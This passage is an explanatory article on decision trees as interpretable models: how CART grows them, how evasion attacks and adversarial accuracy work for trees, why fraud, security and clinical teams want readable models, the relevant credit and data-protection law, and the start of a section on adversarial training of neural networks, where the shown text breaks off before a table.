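# Decision trees as interpretable models in fraud detection, security and health care, and whether they can resist attack

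## How a decision tree works and how it is evaded

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction by sorting an input through a series of yes/no questions. Each question compares one feature of the input, such as the amount of a payment, with a fixed threshold, and the answer determines which question comes next. After a few questions, the input reaches an end point, which holds the prediction. Researchers have studied decision trees since the 1960s, and the models remain common in finance, computer security and health care, where someone may have to justify an individual decision to the person it affects. A small tree fits on one page, and anyone who can read a flowchart can check it.

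People also have reasons to get around these decisions. A thief who learns that a bank checks payments above €400 more closely can pay €399. Neural networks have a similar weakness, and most research on it has focused on them. The first attack designed for trees dates from 2016, and the first general method of training them to resist attack dates from 2019. It is still an open question whether one model can be both small enough to read and hard to evade.

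### Reading a tree

Each question in a tree is called a split, and it compares a feature with a threshold. The end points are called leaves. The depth of a tree is the number of splits on the longest path from the top to a leaf. The card-fraud tree below, an invented example, has three splits, four leaves and a depth of two.

- Is the amount above €400?
  - Yes. Is the card outside its usual country?
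    - Yes: **fraud** (the "large, abroad" leaf)
    - No: **legitimate** ("large, at home")
  - No. Have fewer than five minutes passed since the last payment?
    - Yes: **fraud** ("small, rapid")
    - No: **legitimate** ("small, spaced")

The tree flags a large payment only if it is made away from home, and a small one only if it comes soon after another, since thieves often test a stolen card with several small purchases in a row. It classifies a €900 payment abroad as fraud, but passes a €900 payment at home and a €30 payment made an hour after the previous one.

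Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ leaves, which is 16 at depth four and 1,024 at depth ten. People won't read a thousand leaves, so researchers who care about legibility cap the depth. Vos (2020) stopped at five levels in *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, and Vos and Verwer (2020) stopped at four in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*.

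Under such a cap a tree is an interpretable model, meaning one small and simple enough that its own structure is the explanation. To say why the tree above blocked a €900 payment abroad, an analyst reads out two answers: the amount was over €400, and the card was outside its usual country. Nothing else entered into the decision. A post-hoc explanation is something else, an account of a prediction that a separate method produces afterwards, usually because the model is too big to read. It might be a ranking of the features that seem to have mattered most. Such an account can be wrong about the model it describes. The two answers from the tree can't be wrong in that way, because they are the computation. (They can still be bad reasons for calling a payment fraud, which is a different complaint.)

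### How CART grows a tree

The usual way to build a tree from data is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the training examples in one group, tries every available split, keeps the best one, and repeats the procedure on each of the two smaller groups. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one class or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

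"Best" needs a definition. CART uses Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are in a group. If a share $p$ of the group belongs to one class and the remaining $1-p$ to the other, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 .$$

This is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back before drawing again) belong to different classes. It is zero when all members share one class and reaches its maximum, 0.5, when the classes are equal in number. A split produces a left group of $n_L$ examples and a right group of $n_R$, and its score is the average of the two impurities, weighted by size:

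$$S = \frac{n_L\,G_L + n_R\,G_R}{n_L + n_R} .$$

CART chooses the split with the lowest $S$. Some other algorithms use information gain, which is based on logarithms, but the choice hardly matters. Vos and Verwer cite a comparison in which the two criteria behaved differently in only about 2% of cases.

Twenty invented payments are enough to grow the fraud tree. Eight are fraudulent and twelve legitimate, so the impurity at the start is $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$. Suppose that eight of the twenty are above €400, six of them fraudulent. That group has an impurity of 0.375. The twelve smaller payments include two frauds and have an impurity of 0.278. The weighted score is

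$$\frac{8 \times 0.375 + 12 \times 0.278}{20} \approx 0.32 .$$

The other two splits leave more impurity than the split on amount. Suppose nine of the payments were made abroad, six of them fraudulent. Splitting on country first then leaves an impurity of 0.36. Only two payments, both fraudulent and both small, came within five minutes of the previous one, and splitting on that first leaves 0.40. CART therefore splits on amount first. Among the eight large payments, the six made abroad are all fraudulent and the two made at home are both legitimate, so a split on country brings the impurity to zero. Among the twelve small payments, splitting on whether a payment came within five minutes of the previous one separates the two frauds from the rest. The tree is then finished because every group is pure.

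The procedure is greedy, meaning that it fixes the best split at each step and never revises an earlier one. Vos and Verwer (2022) point out in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* that greedy algorithms can return arbitrarily bad trees, because they can miss a split that scores poorly on its own but leads to a much better tree. The alternative is to search for the best whole tree, but this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases as the data grow. *Optimal Decision Trees*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, notes that methods based on general-purpose solvers often do not scale beyond a few hundred examples and shallow trees. Most trees in use are grown greedily, which takes seconds.

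Many applications use a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees into one prediction. A random forest trains each tree on a random resample of the data, lets it consider only some of the features, and averages the outputs. Boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Boosted trees are very accurate on tabular data. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that 17 of the 29 winning entries published on the blog of the contest site Kaggle in 2015 used the boosting software XGBoost. Ensembles are harder to read than single trees, because the number of separate regions in which an ensemble can give different answers grows exponentially with the number of trees.

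### What counts as an attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at prediction time so that the model gives the wrong answer, but does not alter the model or its training data. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Vos gives the example of a spam filter that looks for capital letters and exclamation marks. Once spammers learn this, they use fewer of both.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues contradict the belief that lacking a useful gradient makes decision trees more robust than neural networks. Standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. A tree's output is constant over whole regions and jumps at their boundaries, so almost everywhere a tiny change has no effect. An attacker therefore has to search differently, but the search is far easier for a single tree than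 for a network.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on which features the attacker can change, in which direction and by how much. A threat model describes these limits, and Vos's fuller version also covers what the attacker knows and wants. In this section, the attacker knows the whole tree, which researchers call the white-box setting, and wants the tree to assign a wrong label, no matter which one.

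The most common limit on the size of the change is the L-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), in which each feature may move by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one, and $j$ runs over the features. With two features, the points within reach form a square around the original; with more, a box. Only the largest single move counts. An attacker who has shifted the amount by the full $\varepsilon$ can still shift the time by the full $\varepsilon$ as well. This suits trees, because each split tests only one feature at a time. It suits fraud less well, since a real thief may find some features free to change and others impossible.

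Adversarial accuracy is the share of test cases still classified correctly after the attacker has made the best allowed change to each. For a tree $T$ and $n$ test cases $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x') = y_i\big] .$$

The bracket is 1 if the tree labels the changed input $x'$ correctly and 0 if not. The minimum is taken over every $x'$ the attacker can choose, so a single change that causes a wrong label makes the input count as an error. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and its value never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows.

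Some researchers report how much inputs must change, on average, before the model misclassifies them. Vos and Verwer chose not to use this measure because it assumes that an attacker can change every feature without limit and with equal effort. The two payments worked out below show a simpler way it can mislead.

### Each leaf is a box

A payment reaches the "small, spaced" leaf if its amount is at most €400 and it comes at least five minutes after the last one, whatever the country. These conditions describe a box in feature space, which has one axis for each feature. The box is bounded on the amount and time axes and unbounded on the country axis. Every leaf of a tree of this kind is a box, because each split on the path to it sets a limit on one axis. If a path tests the amount twice, the tighter limit holds. The boxes do not overlap, and together they fill the space.

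An attacker gains nothing by moving an input about inside its own box, where the prediction is constant. All that matters is which other boxes are within reach. Vos and Verwer use this fact in a proof: the worst case over all the infinitely many allowed changes is the same as the worst case over the leaves that those changes can reach. The leaves are few, so the attacker can check every one. If a leaf's box runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$ on feature $j$, its L-infinity distance from an input $x$ is

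$$d(x, \text{leaf}) = \max_j\ \max\,(l_j - x_j,\ x_j - u_j,\ 0) .$$

The distance from an input to a leaf's box is the largest amount by which any single feature falls outside the box. The optimal attack computes this distance for every leaf with an incorrect label and moves the input into the nearest one.

Two fraudulent payments on the invented tree show the method. One is for €410 and the other for €900, and both are made abroad, thirty minutes after the previous payment on the card. Euros, minutes and countries have no common unit, so amounts, assumed to run from €0 to €2,000, and times, assumed to run from 0 to 60 minutes, are each rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. Switching the country answer from yes to no counts as a move of 1.

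| Leaf | Label | Distance from the €410 payment | Distance from the €900 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, abroad | fraud | 0 (starting leaf) | 0 (starting leaf) |
| Large, at home | legitimate | 1 | 1 |
| Small, rapid | fraud | no use to the thief | no use to the thief |
| Small, spaced | legitimate | 0.005 (€10 less) | 0.25 (€500 less) |

For both payments, the nearest leaf with the wrong label is "small, spaced". A thief would have to lower the €410 payment by €10 to reach it, and the €900 payment by €500. Under a threat model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, amounts can change by up to €200, so the first payment can evade the tree. The second cannot, because €700 is still large and the card is still abroad. The tree's ordinary accuracy on the two payments is therefore 100%, but its adversarial accuracy is 50%. The average distance to the nearest leaf with the wrong label is about 0.13, which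 is more than $\varepsilon$ even though one of the two payments can evade the tree.

If the €410 payment had come two minutes after the last one instead of thirty, cutting the amount alone would have moved it to the "small, rapid" leaf, which is also labeled fraud. The thief would have to cut the amount by €10 and wait three more minutes. The scaled changes are 0.005 and 0.05, and the L-infinity distance is the larger of the two, 0.05.

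A threat model that limits changes to one input does not cover attacks spread over several payments, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. A thief who wants €900 can make three payments of €300, more than five minutes apart, and all three fall in "small, spaced".

Within a stated threat model, though, the check is exact. When no wrongly labelled leaf lies within $\varepsilon$, the search has proved that no attack on that input exists. Such a proof is called a certificate. Attacks on neural networks seldom give this assurance, because a failed gradient search may only mean that the search was poor. At depth four the certificate costs at most sixteen comparisons. (For an ensemble the attacker needs a compatible combination of leaves, one from each tree, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, call a leaf tuple, and the count of combinations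 explodes.)

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes the earliest attack on trees. The attack starts from the leaf that the input falls into, climbs one split, and searches the other side for a leaf with a different label. It climbs another level only if there is none, so it does not have to check every leaf. It then changes the features used in the splits between the two leaves so that the input ends up in the new one.

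This attack is quick and finds a leaf with a wrong label if the tree has one, but the nearest leaf on the diagram may not be the nearest in feature space. In the invented tree, the first split above "large, abroad" is the country question, and on its other side is "large, at home", labelled legitimate. The attack stops there, so the thief with the €410 payment would have to use the card at home, when taking €10 off the price would have been enough.

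Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not minimise the change to the input. On images of handwritten digits, the changes were still small, averaging about 1% when summed over the pixels. They tuned their attacks on the other kinds of model in the comparison to a common strength, and those changes averaged 11.5%. A path through a tree tests only a few features, so an attacker has only a few to alter.

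### Why thresholds end up close to the data

The €410 payment was easy to disguise because it lay only €10 from the threshold. Ordinary training does not prevent thresholds from falling this close to examples. The score $S$ is calculated from four numbers, the counts of each class on each side of the split, so it does not depend on how far any example lies from the threshold.

If, among the twenty training payments, the largest in the lower group was for €390 and the smallest in the upper group was for €410, every threshold between those two values gives the same counts and the same score. Common software picks the midpoint, €400, which is the best choice within that gap. But the size of the gap had no effect on the choice of split. Had the two payments been for €100 and €700, the score would still have been 0.32, and a thief would have had to change the amount by €300 instead of €10 to cross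 the threshold. A bigger data set makes evasion easier, if anything, because the values are closer together, and a million payments will include some at €399 and some at €401.

The choice between features suffers from the same blindness, and there it does more damage. Chen and colleagues draw ten points that an algorithm can split in two ways. A split on one feature classifies eight of the ten correctly, but all ten points lie so close to the line that an attacker can push any of them across, and accuracy under attack is zero. A split on the other feature gets only seven right, and it gets the same seven right whatever the attacker does. Ordinary training takes the first, for the sake of one extra point. (Robust training, which scores a split after the attacker has moved the points, takes the second.)

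Deeper trees are more exposed to evasion because each additional split adds a boundary to the input space, and inputs that were far from any boundary may now be close to one.

### How ordinary trees fare

Vos and Verwer measured the damage on fourteen public data sets. They trained natural trees, meaning trees grown with no attacker in mind, to a maximum depth of four. They checked every leaf for every test case, as above, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and averaged the results over five splits of the data into training and test sets.

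| Data set | Examples | Features | Adversarial accuracy of natural trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam or ordinary email) | 4,601 | 57 | .340 |
| Breast cancer (benign or malignant tumour) | 569 | 30 | .341 |
| Sonar (echo from metal or rock) | 208 | 60 | .049 |
| Haberman (survival after surgery) | 306 | 3 | .722 |

A rule that ignores the input and always predicts the most common class is a useful baseline. With two classes, it is right at least half the time, and nobody can evade it. On five of the fourteen data sets, including spambase, breast cancer and sonar, the natural trees classified well before the attack but were right less than half the time under attack, which is worse than the baseline. On sonar, the attacker could make the tree misclassify about 95% of test cases.

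These figures come from a harsh threat model, in which the attacker could alter examples of both classes. A legitimate email moved into the spam leaf therefore counts as a failure too, although its sender would have little reason to move it there. Vos tested spambase against a more realistic attacker, who could alter only spam and only by adding words. The ordinary tree scored .777 both with and without the attack. He had chosen that tree's settings for their performance under attack, which raises its score under attack, but most of the difference from .340 probably comes from the threat model. If the tree flagged a message for having too many words of one kind, adding words does little to help the spammer.

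On the Haberman data set, robust training did not improve on the natural trees' adversarial accuracy of .722. Two robust methods also scored .722, and a third scored .706. Vos and Verwer's explanation is that the features that predict well have values more than 0.1 apart, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.1 can't move an example across a threshold.

SCI2S's *Haberman's Survival data set*, a description from a research group at the University of Granada, lists a patient's age, the year of the operation and a count from 0 to 52, which UCI's *Haberman's Survival* identifies as the number of affected lymph nodes. All three are whole numbers. A threshold halfway between two consecutive whole numbers is 0.5 from each, so a shift of 0.1 cannot move a value across it.

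That argument works only if the features kept their original units. They probably did, since the 2020 paper mentions no rescaling and its results differ from those of the later paper in a way that suggests there was none. In 2022 Vos and Verwer rescaled every feature to the range from 0 to 1, so that $\varepsilon$ became a fraction of the range. On haberman, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 then amounted to about two and a half years of age or two and a half lymph nodes, and natural trees dropped to .677 while robust trees scored .742. The scores of natural trees on a data set of banknote measurements changed far more, from .930 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in 2020 to .589 at 0.09 and .491 at 0.11 after rescaling. The two experiments differ in other ways, such as how they set the depth of the trees, but those differences seem too small to explain so large a fall.

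So 0.1 in the earlier table was probably a tenth of whatever unit each feature came in, which is a large change for some data sets and no change at all for haberman. Vos and Verwer later called the choice of attack strength in previous work, including their own, arbitrary. The scores on spambase and sonar do collapse under the attacker they specified, but the scores do not rank the data sets by how easy they are to attack. The .722 on haberman is also a weak result, because 73.5% of the patients belong to the more common class and always predicting that class would have done slightly better than the tree.

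## Why fraud, security and health-care teams want interpretable models

Ordinary decision trees are easy to evade. Teams that still use them usually do so because someone has to act on a prediction or answer for it. Who that person is and what they need from the model differ between fraud detection, security and health care.

### Who has to read the model

An investigator reviewing payments flagged by a bank's fraud model has a few minutes for each and needs to know what to check first. A customer whose card was declined wants to know why, and bank staff have to give them an answer. Vos and Verwer use bank fraud detection to motivate their work on robust trees, because a bank wants to understand how its model predicts fraud and also wants the model to be hard to evade.

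Until 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a boosted ensemble of hundreds of decision trees with 315 inputs to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigation. Each tree worked like the small fraud tree in the previous section, but nobody could read hundreds of them together. That year, the city's auditors objected that residents could not find out whether the algorithm had picked them, and the city suspended it. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and found, in an analysis published in 2023, that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score.

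In network security, analysts sort through alerts, many of them false alarms. If a model gives only a score of 0.93, the analyst has to investigate the alert from scratch. Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built small decision trees that imitate published black-box detectors to see what the detectors relied on. One neural network appeared to separate VPN traffic from ordinary traffic almost perfectly. The tree showed that the network used header fields that differed only because of how researchers had recorded the two kinds of traffic. An imitation tree is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong about the model it imitates, but anyone could check the data for the fault this one pointed to.

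Clinicians at the bedside need a model they can use quickly and understand well enough to overrule. Breiman and his colleagues opened their 1984 book on CART with a tree for heart-attack patients in San Diego. Doctors had recorded 19 measurements in the first 24 hours, and the tree used three of them. It classified patients as at high risk of dying within a month if their systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below, or if they were over 62 and had an abnormally fast heartbeat.

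The PECARN rules, named after a North American research network for children's emergency care, have been used far more. They identify children with head injuries who can safely go without a CT scan, whose radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. Kuppermann and colleagues (2009) enrolled 42,412 children and used tree-growing software to derive one rule for those under two and another for older children. Each rule has six warning signs, such as vomiting or a severe headache in older children, and a child with none of them is at very low risk. In the validation group, the rule for under-twos caught all 25 serious brain injuries, and the rule for older children caught 61 of 63.

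*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of decision tree in which, along any path, leaves with higher risk come nearer the top. One example predicts deaths in intensive care from patients' worst readings on the first day. A clinician who follows the tree's questions in order identifies the patients in greatest danger after the fewest answers.

The best-known warning from medicine comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a set of readable rules trained on the same data included one that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them in intensive care right away. If a hospital had sent them home because of this rule, some of them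 would have died. The researchers decided against using the network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not tell what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues (2015) later found the asthma pattern with an additive model, which is not a tree. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect the contribution from asthma and delete it.

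### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Many teams respond to such cases by keeping the complex model and adding a post-hoc explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that teams should instead build an interpretable model for decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

Her first argument is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person relying on it does not know which ones.

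People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms contain an error. (With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is about 73%.) COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is. A judge could see that omission at once in a transparent model and would know to allow for it.

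Rudin then argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She writes that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well when the data are structured and the features meaningful. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions that they could then correct.

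Rudin draws two possible rules from this. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the stricter rule would require the deployer to show that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Rudin concedes that companies make money from secret models, that interpretable ones take more computing and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody who can build them.

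Both rules depend on how often the accuracy is equal, and COMPAS is weak evidence on that. Experts designed it by hand, as Rudin acknowledges, so the fact that a three-rule model matches it is little evidence that such a model would match boosted trees. Rearrest is also hard for any model to predict. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A few data sets with a large gap would not refute that, but they would matter a great deal to a team whose own data were among them.

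### How much accuracy a readable tree loses

Rudin objects to comparing the CART algorithm of 1984 with a deep network of 2018. A fair test should use one of the newer algorithms that search for a good overall tree. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Rudin, reports such a test on 17 data sets. It compares single sparse trees, grown by a near-optimal search, with the boosted trees of XGBoost. The last column of the table is calculated from their accuracies.

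| Data set | Single tree | XGBoost | Tree's errors per 100 XGBoost errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | .705 | .712 | 102 |
| Adult (income bracket) | .860 | .870 | 108 |
| Droid (Android malware) | .963 | .972 | 132 |
| Spambase (spam email) | .925 | .953 | 158 |
| Phishing (fraudulent websites) | .953 | .973 | 177 |

Over all 17 data sets, the median gap is 1.5 percentage points. On six, the tree is less than a point behind or slightly ahead, and on another six it is more than two points behind, with a largest gap of 6.6. Heile and colleagues say that single trees match black boxes mainly where the data are noisy. This makes sense because two borrowers may have identical records until one loses a job, which no model can foresee, so added complexity does little to improve predictions. Whether a website is fraudulent does not depend on such chance events, and a more complex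 model continues to improve predictions.

So the loss in accuracy is small on this credit data but matters on the security data. The two-point gap on phishing means about 470 mistakes in 10,000 for the tree, compared with 270 for XGBoost. People also actively try to evade security models, so a team that chooses a readable model loses ordinary accuracy before it gives up any for robustness.

On credit data, single trees look worse when measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) tested models on 17 data sets with at most 2,500 records each. On a credit data set, a carefully tuned CART tree scored .700, XGBoost .788 and an ensemble of neural networks .792. Their own method, in which a language model builds and edits the tree, raised the single tree's score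 to .717, still about .07 below XGBoost.

The difference from HELOC is probably due in part to the measure. Accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each case falls, while AUC depends on how well the model ranks all the cases. A tree with ten leaves can give at most ten different scores, so all the cases in a leaf tie. These ties may not matter for a yes/no decision, but they do matter to a lender who sets interest rates by risk, or to a fraud desk that works down its queue from the top. However, one tree-learning method beat every individual black box on a data set about blood donors, scoring .774 against at most .742.

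Searching for an optimal tree reduces size more reliably than it improves accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 79 classification data sets, optimal sparse trees were very slightly less accurate than ordinary trees of up to six levels. The optimal trees had far fewer nodes but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. The study did not include black-box models. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees* (2024) reports that optimal trees are on average both smaller and more accurate if the user tunes their settings.

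Additive models come closer to the performance of boosted trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, averaged an AUC of .9080 on 24 real data sets, against .9094 for LightGBM's boosted trees. But it had 2,278 components on average, and although a doctor can inspect the curve for asthma in such a model, nobody will read all of it. The study's own models had roughly a hundred components and trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

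Boosted trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), so networks are not the main competitor here. Networks do better on very large data sets with poorly defined features. Each split in a tree tests one feature, so trees are of little use on scans or photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing.

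Heile and colleagues also offer a compromise in which a short sequence of sparse trees handles most cases and some leaves pass the rest on to XGBoost. With at most a quarter of cases passed on, accuracy on phishing rose to .9728, practically equal to XGBoost's .9733. The drawback is that the hard cases go to the black box. They report that the error rate on those cases can be more than ten times the simple tree's error rate on the cases it keeps, so the people most likely to have received a wrong decision have no readable reason for it.

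### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A decision tree of depth four meets these requirements almost by construction, because each decision depends on at most four tests, but a post-hoc explanation that names the wrong factor does not meet them.

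A lender still has this duty when it buys the model from someone else. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, a circular from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), held lenders responsible for these notices even when a third party supplied the model. The CFPB says it withdrew or rescinded a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons does not depend on the circular because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The bureau rewrote parts of Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the core changes, and none of them concerns the duty to give reasons. They end liability for neutral-looking practices that fall harder on a protected group, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict credit programmes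 for disadvantaged groups.

Some states go further. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

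Regulation B generally does not treat a card being declined at the till as an adverse action, so the bank does not have to give the customer its reasons.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that data-protection law entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the firm claims trade secrets, a court or data-protection authority must see the material and weigh the interests. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient, because most people could not follow either, but it may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. This is easy to compute for a single tree, because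 the same search an attacker would run for the nearest leaf with a different label also finds the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.

The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Lenders that use high-risk systems have documentation and human-oversight duties, and people significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the 2024 text, these duties start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the original date may not hold. The fraud exemption applies only to the Act's credit-scoring entry, and data-protection law still applies to fraud models that make significant decisions about people without human involvement.

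In the United States, interpretability can help clinical software avoid regulation as a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Another excludes software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The revision relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation, but the agency cannot waive the review condition, because it is in the statute. A clinician can easily review a decision tree with three questions about blood pressure, age and heartbeat, but not a neural network with the same inputs, although the network's developer may try to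 meet the condition by other means.

None of these laws goes as far as Rudin's stricter rule. They require reasons but let the lender or developer choose what kind of model supplies them.

### Where readability fails

Size is the most obvious limit on a tree's interpretability, and greedy training often makes trees larger for no benefit. Rudin writes that a greedily trained tree may use 200 conditions where five would do. Size matters less to a refused borrower, who needs to read only one path, with at most ten conditions in a tree of depth ten, than to an auditor, who has to read every path to learn how the bank treats everyone.

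Even a short path can mislead. Consider a smaller fraud tree that first checks whether the card is abroad and flags the payment if so. If the card is at home, the tree flags the payment only if fewer than five minutes have passed since the last one. A domestic payment two minutes after the previous one follows the path "at home, under five minutes". Being at home made no difference, because the tree would have flagged the same payment abroad, but an investigator reading the path could reasonably conclude that it did.

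Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and João Marques-Silva proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that such redundant conditions can make a path arbitrarily longer than the shortest sufficient reason it contains. Suppose a tree asks up to four questions in a row and flags the payment at the first yes. If only the fourth answer is yes, the path has four conditions, but the last one alone is enough to flag the payment. Finding redundant conditions takes little computation. Software drops one condition at a time and treats it as redundant if the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with a different label. A lender who reads out the path without this check may give an applicant a reason that made no difference to the decision.

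Greedy trees are also unstable. The twenty invented payments in the previous section produced a first split on amount, which scored 0.32 against 0.36 for country. Three of the small legitimate payments came from abroad. If customers had made two of those at home instead, country would have scored 0.25 and become the first split. The tree would then have split foreign payments by amount and domestic ones by the time since the last payment. Each tree classifies its own twenty payments perfectly, but the two can classify new payments differently. For example, a €900 payment at home, two minutes after the previous one, passes the first tree and fails the second. Near-ties are common in real data too. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues warn in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) that with ten features and a depth of four, more than a trillion trees may be almost as good as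 the best. The path accurately shows how one tree reached its decision, but a slightly different sample could have led the bank to give the customer another reason, or another decision.

A split is only as readable as its feature. To protect confidentiality, a widely used public data set of card fraud from the Université Libre de Bruxelles replaces nearly all its original fields with 28 mathematical combinations of them, named V1 to V28. A tree that splits on whether V14 is below −4 is short, but an investigator cannot tell what the split means. Features with plain names can cause problems too. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Anyone can see that a tree splits on rent history, but checking whether rent history stands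 in for race requires data about the borrowers, which the tree does not contain.

### What organisations use

Practice differs between the fields, and reliable counts are scarce. In medicine, the usual interpretable model is a risk score rather than a decision tree. A clinician adds up a few whole numbers for the conditions a patient meets, then looks up the risk for that total. Rudin says physicians have developed hundreds of these scores and use them throughout medicine. Her example, from criminal justice, has five conditions that each add or subtract one point, and a total of 1 means a 50% risk of rearrest. Consumer lenders have long relied on similar scorecards.

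Card fraud detection, by contrast, adopted neural networks early. Falcon, a system that many card issuers use, has relied on them since its launch in 1992. A bank can therefore use a points table to judge a loan application and a neural network to check payments on the resulting card. The law gives it little reason to use an interpretable model for both, since the duty to explain applies mainly to the loan decision. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organisations often use explanations of black-box models only for internal troubleshooting and do not show them to users.

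## Why defended neural networks stay hard to explain

Researchers have made neural networks much harder to evade, but their defences do not show why a network made a decision. If a bank checked card payments with a defended network, its staff would still depend on a post-hoc explanation of each decision, which whoever built the model can manipulate. If the network resisted attack and its explanations were reliable, the bank would have little reason to accept the lower accuracy of a small tree.

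### Adversarial training

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Adversarial training, one of the oldest and most reliable defences, does the same with inputs that an attacker has already changed:

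$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big] .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the attacker's change, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples. In the inner problem, the attacker chooses the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that keep the resulting average loss small.

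Checking every leaf of a single tree solves the inner problem exactly, but for a network, trainers usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any feature that has moved by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit, and repeats this about 7 to 40 times.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured the benefit and the drawback on three image datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

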